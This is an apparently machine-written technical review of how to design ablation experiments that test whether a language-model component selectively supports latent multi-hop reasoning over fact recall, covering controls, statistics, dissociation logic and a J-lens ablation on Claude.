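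Keeping only correctly answered questions can make accuracy appear to drop even without ablation. Suppose the model's answers vary from run to run, and it gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time. If the researcher keeps the questions it got right and asks them again, accuracy will fall from 100% to 60%. Selecting questions in one phrasing and testing them in another causes the same problem. The researcher should therefore run the intact model again on the selected questions and use that second run as the baseline.

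The selection also requires many candidates. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). GPT-4, an older model, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. At Opus 4's rate, a researcher who wanted 200 usable questions would need about 645 candidates. The usable questions would probably also involve better-known facts than the rejected ones, since Opus 4's accuracy rose to 52% on a set of more familiar facts.

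Greenblatt also ran two checks that are useful in any study of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the component questions correctly, so missing facts could explain few of its failures on the full questions. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when allowed to reason in writing, so the questions were clear enough for it to answer.

### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it answers a two-hop question without using the intermediate. Its training data may have included the fact that web-spinning animals have eight legs, in which case the web-spinning question is a recall question with a longer subject. The model may also give the most common answer for the relation, regardless of the subject.

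Shortcuts weaken the test because they let the model answer some questions in the reasoning set by recall. Suppose the model answers every two-hop question correctly, half of them through shortcuts. If the target ablation makes it fail half of the others, two-hop accuracy falls by only 25 points. A component that supplies memorised answers to long questions could also be mistaken for a reasoning component.

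In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested 19 models on real-world facts and filtered out some shortcuts. They removed the source or the first relation from each question and excluded the questions that a model could still answer. In the song example, removing the source would leave a question about the performer's spouse that doesn't name the song. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both facts. These filters catch guesses from part of a question, but not memorised answers to the whole question.

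Greenblatt tried to make both kinds of shortcut difficult by joining largely unrelated facts and choosing relations with many possible answers. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts. In their first experiment, they created 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings. The models learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out chains.

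The models may have failed at two-hop reasoning because they stored the second fact in earlier layers than the first, so the intermediate answer arrived too late to be used. If placement were random, the facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues still tested this explanation by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. In a separate test, they trained the model to represent the intermediate answer at layer 10. Neither change produced two-hop reasoning.

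Other conditions did:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above zero |
| First invented, second known from ordinary training | About 20% |

In the last condition, Llama learned invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala. It was then asked to name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled more than 99% of the first-hop facts and about 65% of the second-hop facts. If the two lookups had succeeded independently, it would have answered roughly 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, about three times the observed 20%.

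No training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so this is strong evidence that the model can join two facts internally. It also suggests that the best questions for an ablation study combine one invented fact with one natural fact. A researcher can select the questions the model answers correctly and be fairly confident that it used the intermediate entity. If both facts are invented and come from separate documents, the model has no two-hop ability to damage. If the facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to find them and doesn't need to recall anything. However, training on invented facts changes the model, and it may store the new facts differently from the old ones.

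A model can also use a shortcut and the longer route on the same question. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both kinds of circuit side by side. Swapping the intermediate, as in the experiment that changed "spider" to "ant", shows which route determined the answer. But selecting questions by this test would be circular if the target ablation removed the same directions that the swap changed, because the test would favour questions on which those directions matter.

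### Whether the hops happen in order

The compounding calculation assumes that the second lookup follows the first. Liu and colleagues call this the hop-aligned view and tested it on questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B answered correctly. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts the residual stream vector from one token and layer into another prompt, which prompts the model to generate a description of it. For each entity in the chain, they recorded the earliest layer that produced a description containing the entity's name. If the hop-aligned view is correct, the intermediate entities should appear at earlier layers than the final answer.

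In Llama, they often did not. The table compares the first intermediate, read at the last token of the question's subject, with the final answer, read at the last token of the question. The last column counts only questions where both were readable.

| Hops | Average layer of first intermediate | Average layer of final answer | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% of 258 |
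| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% of 185 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% of 116 |

The paper's main text reports no inversion for two-hop questions. This holds on average, but the answer still appeared first on more than a third of the individual questions. In GPT-J, the final answer appeared later on average than the first intermediate at every chain length, so the inversion is weaker than Llama's four-hop result suggests.

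Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. Their intervention results partly support this. Corrupting early activations at the question's final tokens harmed GPT-J more than corrupting those at the subject, but it did much less harm in Llama.

Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, and Liu and colleagues note that a common country or city in that text may match an entity in the chain by chance. Recording the earliest match worsens this, because a single false match can make an entity seem to appear many layers too early. With their stricter filter across the whole dataset, the four-hop averages in Llama were nearly the same, at 5.9 for the first intermediate and 5.8 for the answer. An answer that Patchscopes can read from a layer may also have no effect on the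 model's output.

Even so, the results weaken the case for ablating a band of middle layers on the assumption that it lies between the two lookups. On some questions, the answer may already be present before the band begins. Parallel routes also change the effects of generic damage. If a chain of two lookups survives with probability 0.81 and an independent direct route survives with probability 0.5, the model answers correctly with probability

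$$1 - (1 - 0.81)(1 - 0.5) = 0.905$$

The two-hop question is then about as robust as a one-hop question whose lookup survives 90% of the time. Compounding can therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of generic damage on two-hop questions, so researchers should measure fragility with random controls on the actual questions. The next section uses those measurements to test for a selective effect.

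### Where recall ends and reasoning begins

Whether a question needs one lookup or two depends partly on how familiar its wording is. Greenblatt excluded questions about "the 17th US president" because the phrase is so common that models probably treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. "The animal that spins webs" may be similar. The swap experiment suggests that Claude represents the spider as an intermediate step, but an early layer could produce that representation by recognising a stock phrase.

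Arithmetic is also hard to classify. A model has probably memorised 7 × 8 and probably has to calculate 47 × 86, but no clear line separates the two kinds. The number of hops in a question also depends on whether arithmetic steps are counted. The Nobel Prize question above counts as two hops, for the atomic number and the prizewinner, although the model also has to add 1900.

Greenblatt compared sums of facts with chains that continue from the sum. One kind of question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. The other asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. In the most favourable prompt setup for each model, the results were:

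| Question | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The element question requires one more lookup, and both models know the elements well, yet accuracy fell by 53 to 78 points. The two sets use slightly different facts, but that could hardly explain the drop. Looking up several facts separately and adding them seems much easier than looking up a fact that depends on an earlier result.

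Ablation studies can also compare the sum of two facts with a two-hop question. Both need two lookups, but in the two-hop question the second lookup depends on the first. If an ablation harms performance on both equally, compounding errors across the two lookups could explain the damage. If it harms the two-hop question much more when the model's initial confidence was the same on both, the damage may involve passing the first lookup's result to the second. The sum also requires addition, which researchers would need to test separately.

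Once the model has written "John Lennon" as an intermediate step, naming his spouse is a single-fact recall question whose subject is already in the context. The model still has to select which fact to recall next, but it no longer has to represent the intermediate answer in a form that later layers can use within the same forward pass. An ablation that ruins two-hop answers given without written steps may therefore leave written reasoning intact.

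Written reasoning also has more tokens in which generic damage can cause an error. If each of 200 tokens avoids a fatal error with probability 0.999, the whole text avoids one only 82% of the time, though a model that notices its mistakes would do better. A one-word recall answer would avoid one 99.9% of the time. A fairer recall task would have the model write a list of unrelated facts of about the same length as the reasoning.

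When a task requires an immediate answer, the researcher has to check that the model gives one both before and after the ablation. Otherwise, an ablation that made the model write out its steps could appear to improve its internal reasoning. Balesni and colleagues rejected answers that contained the intermediate result, and Greenblatt accepted only the answer itself, apart from a few stock openings.

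Extra text after a question can improve a model's accuracy even when the text contains no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The model apparently used the extra positions for computation. Two-hop and recall questions should therefore match in the amount of text that follows them, as well as in length.

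### How the linear reasoning features study sorts its questions

The claim that a single direction governs reasoning and memorisation, mentioned in the first section, comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. To find the direction, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of many reasoning questions and subtracted the average for memory questions:

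$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reasoning}}(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{memory}}(h)$$

The meaning of r therefore depends on how they sorted the questions. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning set, and the rest went into the memory set, including those at exactly 0.5, which indicated a mixture. They assigned each of their other datasets entirely to one set. The word problems in GSM8K and its multilingual version counted as reasoning. PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark counted as memory.

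The labels "reasoning" and "recall" describe what questions seem to require, but the claim is about what the model does. A model that has memorised a mathematics problem can answer it by recall. Hong and colleagues suspect that this happened with GSM8K. Suppressing the direction harmed performance on GSM8K less than on a version with changed numbers, and slight suppression improved performance on GSM8K. If they are right, these models answered some questions in the reasoning set by recall.

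Wording alone could also separate the two sets, since word problems contain numbers and ask for a calculation, while PopQA questions contain names and ask for a fact. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the two sets across formats, subjects and languages. Within MMLU-Pro, which uses a single format, the position of Llama3-8B's activations along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Format alone is therefore unlikely to explain the separation. But questions that need reasoning may contain more quantities, conditions and technical terms in any subject or language, and these features could affect both GPT-4o's scores and the activations' position along the direction.

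Activations from two coding datasets fell near the boundary between the reasoning and recall sets. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that coding needs both memory and reasoning. Activations could also fall there because code resembles neither set, so their position alone doesn't show that coding uses both.

The interventions provide better evidence. Adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions improved most scores. Llama3-8B's score rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the memory part. Suppressing the direction more strongly raised accuracy on the memory part and lowered it on the word problems with changed numbers. Generic damage is unlikely to improve one task while harming the other, so this is evidence that the direction has a specific effect. It does not show that the effect is on reasoning,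 because a direction that shifted the model between calculating and naming might produce the same pattern.

The main experiments don't include random directions with strengths tuned in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of each improvement came from the tuning. This matters particularly for a set of 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose labels disagreed with their position along the direction. Moving the activations towards the labelled side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen because every original answer was wrong. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and a model that picked at random from the nine other than its original wrong answer would be right about 11% of the time.

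Researchers could test the direction more rigorously by computing a second one from matched pairs of two-hop and recall questions with the same answers, lengths and margins, then comparing it with the original. If the two directions were nearly perpendicular, the original would probably reflect differences between the datasets other than reasoning versus recall. If they were similar, differences in answer type and difficulty would no longer explain the original direction well.

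## Testing whether the damage is selective

With a matched control and two comparable sets of questions, an ablation study yields four losses of accuracy, because the target ablation and the control each affect both tasks. The selective effect combines them into one number:

$$S = (R_T - R_C) - (F_T - F_C)$$

Here R is the drop in accuracy on reasoning questions, F is the drop on single-fact questions, and the subscripts T and C stand for the target ablation and the control. Each bracket is how much more accuracy drops under the target ablation than under the control. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction.

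### Two invented results

In this example, the raw result suggests that the component serves reasoning:

| | Two-hop drop | Single-fact drop |
|---|---|---|
| Target ablation | 30 points | 5 points |
| Matched control | 28 points | 4 points |

The target ablation lowers scores by 30 points on two-hop questions and 5 points on single-fact questions. The random control lowers them by 28 and 4 points, so S = (30 − 28) − (5 − 4) = 1 point, and the target ablation appears to do more damage to two-hop questions mainly because those questions are more fragile.

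The control can also reveal selectivity that the raw result hides:

| | Two-hop drop | Single-fact drop |
|---|---|---|
| Target ablation | 20 points | 20 points |
| Matched control | 5 points | 18 points |

The target ablation lowers scores by 20 points on both recall and two-hop questions. A random change of the same size lowers scores by 18 points on recall, perhaps because the recall questions concern obscure facts, but by only 5 on two-hop questions. S is therefore (20 − 5) − (20 − 18) = 13 points. Almost any change of that size would have caused most of the recall loss, but not most of the two-hop loss.

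Every drop is measured from the intact model's accuracy, so that accuracy cancels out of S. R_T − R_C is accuracy under the control ablation minus accuracy under the target ablation. Researchers still need the intact run to see whether the control did any damage. If it did none, S equals the raw difference between the tasks' drops, and the experiment has not measured how fragile either task is.

Random damage can hurt reasoning more than recall. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by about 6% on the GSM8K word problems and by 0.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with many knowledge questions. The GSM8K figure varied widely. Switching off the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K lowered performance on it by about 41%, so the general fragility of reasoning probably explains only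 a small part of that loss.

### How the scale can change the answer

S can be positive on one scale and negative on another. Suppose the intact model answers 90% of two-hop questions and 99% of single-fact questions correctly. Those accuracies fall to 80% and 98% under the control, and to 60% and 90% under the target ablation.

| Scale | Extra two-hop loss | Extra single-fact loss | S |
|---|---|---|---|
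| Accuracy points | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Loss relative to intact accuracy | 22.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.98 | 1.69 | −0.71 |

Ablating the target harms reasoning more than recall when the damage is measured in accuracy points, but harms recall more when it is measured in log-odds. The log-odds result differs because the error rate on single-fact questions rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while the error rate on two-hop questions doubles.

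The margin, a difference in logits, could give yet another result. If the target lowers every margin by 2 logits more than the control does, S is zero on that scale. Accuracy will still fall more on two-hop questions if more of them had margins below 2 logits.

Psychologists have debated this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that a response probability matters only as a measure of some underlying quantity, so researchers have to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explained that a change of scale can remove any interaction that lacks a crossover. In an ablation study, a crossover means that ablating the target harms reasoning more than ablating the control does, but harms recall less. An order-preserving change of scale cannot remove a crossover,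 because it cannot alter which of two scores on the same task is higher.

Most real results will lack a crossover. Even then, if accuracy under the control is the same on both tasks, S has the same sign on any scale that preserves order and treats the tasks alike, such as accuracy points or log-odds. The sign then depends only on which task scores lower under the target. This is another reason to match questions by margin, as the previous section recommended.

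Accuracy is also a poor measure of damage when it starts near 0% or 100%. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2-small, which scored 99.5% on copying a word from earlier in the prompt and 0% on simple sums. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still change on both tasks.

Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the others alongside it. Accuracy suits claims about how often the model fails, while the margin suits claims about how much a component supports the answer. If the sign of S differs between scales, the data don't establish that the damage is selective, and researchers need a better-matched set of questions.

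### Random draws as a null distribution

To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the researcher computes the gap G, the reasoning drop minus the recall drop, for the target and for each of B random controls. S is the target's gap minus the controls' average gap. The p-value depends on how many controls have a gap at least as large as the target's:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : G_b \ge G\}}{B + 1}$$

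The added 1 counts the target itself, because if the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank. Phipson and Smyth (2010) note in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that published p-values are often calculated without it, which makes them too small by about 1/B. With the 1 included, p is at least 1/(B + 1), however large the target's effect.

The limit is stricter when a study tests several components. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) points out that the smallest possible corrected p-value is then m/(B + 1).

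| Random draws | Smallest p, one test | Smallest p, 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Kadir and Sonntag (2026) encountered this limit in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which tests Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 12 methods to select sets of 100 attention heads, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell when each set could not attend to the image. They compared ten of the sets with 20 random sets each from the same layers, and the other two with 250 each. Only the two sets with 250 controls had a significant effect after Holm's correction. At least two of the other sets also lowered the probability more than all 20 of their controls did, but 20 controls were too few to give a p-value small enough to pass the correction.

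A small sample of random heads can mislead in either direction. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found a head whose removal lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing three random heads from early layers, one at a time, changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. A researcher who had drawn only the first two would have concluded that random heads don't matter. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads for each band of layers.

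When draws take a lot of compute, a study might run only a few and report how many standard deviations separate the target from the controls. *Wanted* (2003), on comparing one patient with a few healthy people, uses the t-distribution because a small sample's standard deviation is only an estimate. A target 2.5 standard deviations above the average of five controls has a one-sided p of 0.006 under the normal distribution, but about 0.04 with the t-distribution. Both calculations assume that the controls' scores follow a bell curve, and the 45-point head suggests that random ablations can have a long tail. Ranking the target among many draws avoids that assumption.

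Huang's experiment shows why the test should use the gap in damage between the two tasks. He selected five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random sets lowered it as much. But ablating the selected heads also harmed the sums. The gap was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for the random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The heads clearly affected copying in GPT-2-small, but the evidence that they affected it selectively was weak. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the gap passed the same test with p = 0.001. The random sets had the same number of heads as the selected set, but they were not matched on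 perturbation norm.

### Prompts and draws vary separately

Each question should go through both the target and control ablations so that its two answers can be compared directly. Suppose that on 200 two-hop questions, accuracy is 80% under the control and 70% under the target. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 4.3 points. If 30 questions fail only under the target and 10 fail only under the control, a paired analysis reduces the standard error to 3.1 points, because the other 160 questions have the same outcome in both runs. If each two-hop question has its own matched recall question, the pair can be the unit of analysis, with one value of S per pair.

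Adding random draws doesn't make up for having few prompts. If gaps vary between draws with standard deviation σ_draw, and S varies between question pairs with standard deviation σ_prompt, then roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}$$

With σ_draw = 6 points, σ_prompt = 42 points and 200 pairs, the standard error of S is 6.7 points for one draw and 3.0 points for 100 draws. More draws would barely reduce it, because almost all of the remaining error comes from variation among the prompts. An analyst who wrongly treated the 100 draws on 200 pairs as 20,000 independent results would report a standard error of about 0.3 points.

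Resampling the prompts tests whether the result would hold for new questions, while ranking the target among the random draws tests whether it is unusual among components on these questions. A claim about function needs both tests. For each fixed set of heads, Kadir and Sonntag report an interval over 400 questions and, separately, the set's rank among the random sets. In another of their tests, which forced the chosen heads to attend to a particular part of the image, scores for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. An interval over questions for one of those sets would not have shown this spread.

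### Dose curves and equal general damage

So far, each experiment has used one strength of ablation. A dose curve shows the damage at several strengths. For a projection, the researcher can vary the share λ that it removes:

$$h' = h - \lambda\, UU^\top h, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

For heads or directions, the dose can be the number deleted. *Refit the Probe* (2026) plots the loss on a task against the number of deleted directions, with one curve for the target directions and another for random directions at the same layer.

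The points on the random curve are independent only if each dose uses a fresh random draw of heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used five random orderings of all the heads and removed progressively more from the top of each. If a vital head comes early in one ordering, every later point on that curve includes its loss. High doses can also leave too few untargeted heads for a control, as happened in some late layers in *Thought Anchors*. Where the target included 60% of a layer's heads, a control of the same size had to share at least 20% of the layer's heads with it.

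Dose curves also allow a comparison at equal general damage. The researcher measures how much each ablation raises the loss on ordinary text, meaning the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, and strengthens the control until its rise equals the target's. Here is an invented example:

| Ablation | Perturbation norm | Rise in text loss | Two-hop accuracy | Single-fact accuracy |
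|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14 | 0.005 | 89% | 95% |
| Control | 28 | 0.02 | 86% | 94% |
| Control | 56 | 0.08 | 68% | 88% |
| Target | 28 | 0.08 | 50% | 91% |

At equal norm, S is (86 − 50) − (94 − 91) = 33 points. At equal text loss, it is (68 − 50) − (88 − 91) = 21 points. The target disturbed the model more than a random change of the same length, which accounts for 12 of the 33 points. The remaining 21 points are also more convincing because, at equal text loss, the target harms two-hop answers more than the control does but harms recall less.

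Matching by text loss, like matching by KL divergence, corrects for unequal sensitivity, which matching by norm cannot do. But some ordinary text requires reasoning, so this matching can make the control too strong and hide part of a real effect. If 0.06 of the target's 0.08 came from such passages, the general damage would be only 0.02, and the fair comparison would be the control with norm 28. The strengthened control also changes h twice as much as the target, which may push activations further outside their usual range. Reporting both values of S shows how much the conclusion depends on the matching. The researcher can also measure text loss on passages that require little reasoning, such as lists and standard phrases.

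As a related check, Kadir and Sonntag assembled sets of heads likely to matter for many purposes, including heads that attend heavily to text, whole layers, and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. Cutting these sets off from the image gave at most 0.025 on their measure of whether the model needs the heads to use the image, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads. General importance therefore seems a poor explanation for the selected heads' higher score, although Kadir and Sonntag did not adjust the sets to cause equal damage.

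### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the problem of interpreting this pattern to Lashley's rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the rats' ability to run a complex maze, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing up to half of it. This difference doesn't mean that rats have a separate system for complex mazes.

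Tim Shallice named this problem a "resource artefact" in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. It arises when two tasks use the same system but one demands more of it. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Chater and Ganis (1991) compare it to running and walking. Many people can walk normally but hardly run, although both use the same legs and lungs. An ablation that impairs two-hop questions but spares single-fact questions also produces a single dissociation, which may only show that two-hop questions are harder.

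A double dissociation adds a second case with the reverse pattern. The patient HM could repeat five or six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events, while the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. A difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily explain both patients' results on its own.

Shallice showed that different degrees of damage to a single system can sometimes look like selective damage to two. Suppose mild damage leaves recall at 90% and two-hop accuracy at 60%, while severe damage leaves them at 10% and 30%. Each ablation seems to spare a different task, but both damage the same system, and the severe one is worse on both tasks. Ruling out this explanation requires one ablation to harm recall more than the other does, and the other to harm two-hop accuracy more. The crossed result of Fartale and colleagues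 meets this condition, but it comes from only 30 questions per task.

Even a crossover doesn't prove that the tasks use separate systems. Both tasks might use the same two components, with reasoning depending more on one and recall more on the other. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece and argued that double dissociations don't usually reveal a system's modules. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with only one mechanism and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who try hundreds of ablations and report the two most contrasting ones could also find a double dissociation by chance. Selecting components on one set of questions and testing them on another, as Huang did, guards against this.

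Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The dose table contains one, since strengthening the control from 28 to 56 lowers both accuracies, but moving from there to the target lowers two-hop accuracy and raises recall. If each accuracy can only fall as damage increases, differences in the amount of damage alone cannot produce this pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accept that under this assumption a reversed association implies at least two processes, but they show with a counterexample that the processes need not be independent, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim.

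Researchers can test whether the damage is selective by plotting accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other for every condition and strength. If the target's points lie on the same rising curve as the control's, one kind of damage could explain both sets of results, however accuracy is scaled. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this method, called state-trace analysis, to studies that others had cited as evidence for separate intuitive and reflective systems of human reasoning, and many of the dissociations disappeared. Small departures from the curve can be sampling error, so they test whether the best-fitting curve is adequate. In the invented table, the target's 3-point advantage on recall would need several hundred questions to be convincing.

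### Heads that pass the test without carrying the computation

A selective effect shows that a component matters more for one task than another, but not what it contributes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether attention heads that a model needs for a computation also carry an instruction to perform it. If a head carries the instruction to add, moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

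The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five families of computation (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times) and, as a control, a sixth family of factual questions. Quirke zeroed each head at every position and ranked it by the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other. The five highest-ranked heads formed the selected set for that model and family. The selected set was cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family. The table gives some of the results as log-probability losses in nats.

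| Selected heads | Loss on their own family | Largest loss on another family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| Llama, facts | 0.271 | −0.007 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.364 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 |

In Llama, the arithmetic and facts sets show a double dissociation with a crossover. In Mistral, the arithmetic heads damaged arithmetic more than Llama's did, but they harmed another question family just as much. Unlike S, this score doesn't subtract a random control, so it still reflects differences in how fragile the families are. Quirke compared some of the selected sets with random ones and found them unusual, although several of the random distributions had broad tails. Each family has only 25 questions.

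Whether damage looks selective can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In log-probability, the damage from ablating Qwen's arithmetic heads looks strongly selective. But when Quirke counted wrong answers, using a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, the ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points elsewhere, mostly on clock times.

The selected heads passed two further tests. A simple classifier identified a prompt's family from their outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. Restoring a head's original output after ablation could also repair the damage. For the leading head in Qwen's clock-time set, this repaired 82% of the damage when done at the prompt's positions and 6% at the answer's positions. The head therefore seemed to matter while the model processed the question, as it would if it helped to select the computation.

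Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt that added hours to a time into one that subtracted them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats in the control, where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head seems to have carried general information about its original prompt rather than the operation. None of the eight heads and sets of heads that mattered at the prompt's positions transferred a computation cleanly. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family.

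A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that left the task unclear, and Qwen's success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the stated operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest norm-matched control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two had not formed a compact representation of the operation that could be transferred. The method can detect an instruction that transfers in some conditions, but Quirke had no successful example of an attention head overriding an explicit request in a full-sized model. The instruction might also be in MLP layers, in a direction of the residual stream, or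 spread across more heads than the study moved at once.

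## A full example: removing the J-space from Claude and from open models

Quirke ablated the same heads on every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an ablation that changes with each token, removing the directions of the concepts Claude is representing most strongly there. Under this ablation, Claude could no longer answer two-hop questions but could still do many other tasks. Only some of these findings have a random control, and related ablations on open models have had mixed results.

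### The averaged Jacobian and J-lens vectors

The researchers found the directions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream in a middle layer would affect the model's output. A small change to one entry of h at layer ℓ and position t slightly changes each entry of the final layer's vector, both at position t and at later positions t′. The rates of change for all pairs of entries form a d × d matrix, the Jacobian.

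The Jacobian for a single prompt partly reflects what the model is using a concept for in that prompt. To isolate the model's general tendency to mention the concept, the researchers averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Because the average includes later positions, it covers words that the model might say later as well as the next word. Each vocabulary token y has a row u_y in the unembedding matrix, and its J-lens vector at layer ℓ is

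$$v_{y} = J_\ell^\top u_y$$

Moving h a short way along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to say y now or later.

For an invented example with two dimensions, let the row for "spider" be (2, 1) and let

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (1.2, 1), and an activation of (3, 4) gets a score of 1.2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 7.6. An older method, the logit lens, uses the row (2, 1) directly and gives a score of 10. The logit lens treats the middle layer as if it represented concepts the way the last layer does, which works well only near the end of the network.

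Ranking all the tokens by score gives a list of words that describes the activation. In Claude, these lists were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, they named concepts that Claude was using, whether or not it was about to say them. In the last few layers, they mostly predicted the next token. The researchers call the middle range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of whatever information enters a store shared by many brain processes.

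### Why the J-space has no fixed subspace to remove

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and in the workspace layers they jointly span most of the residual stream. Projecting out their whole span would therefore delete nearly everything. The J-space is a narrower set. It contains only the activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce with nonnegative weights:

$$h = \sum_{y \in A} c_y\, v_y, \qquad c_y \ge 0, \qquad |A| \le k$$

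Here A is a set of tokens, and k is usually 25 or less. Each choice of tokens gives a different cone of activations, and the J-space is the union of these cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. The researchers estimated that this component accounts for less than 10% of the variance of Claude's activations at any layer.

The ablation has to choose its directions separately for each token and layer:

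1. Run the intact model and record its ten most likely next tokens at each position.
2. At every position in a band of layers, find the ten most active J-lens vectors, leaving out those of the recorded tokens.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along these ten vectors and let the forward pass continue.

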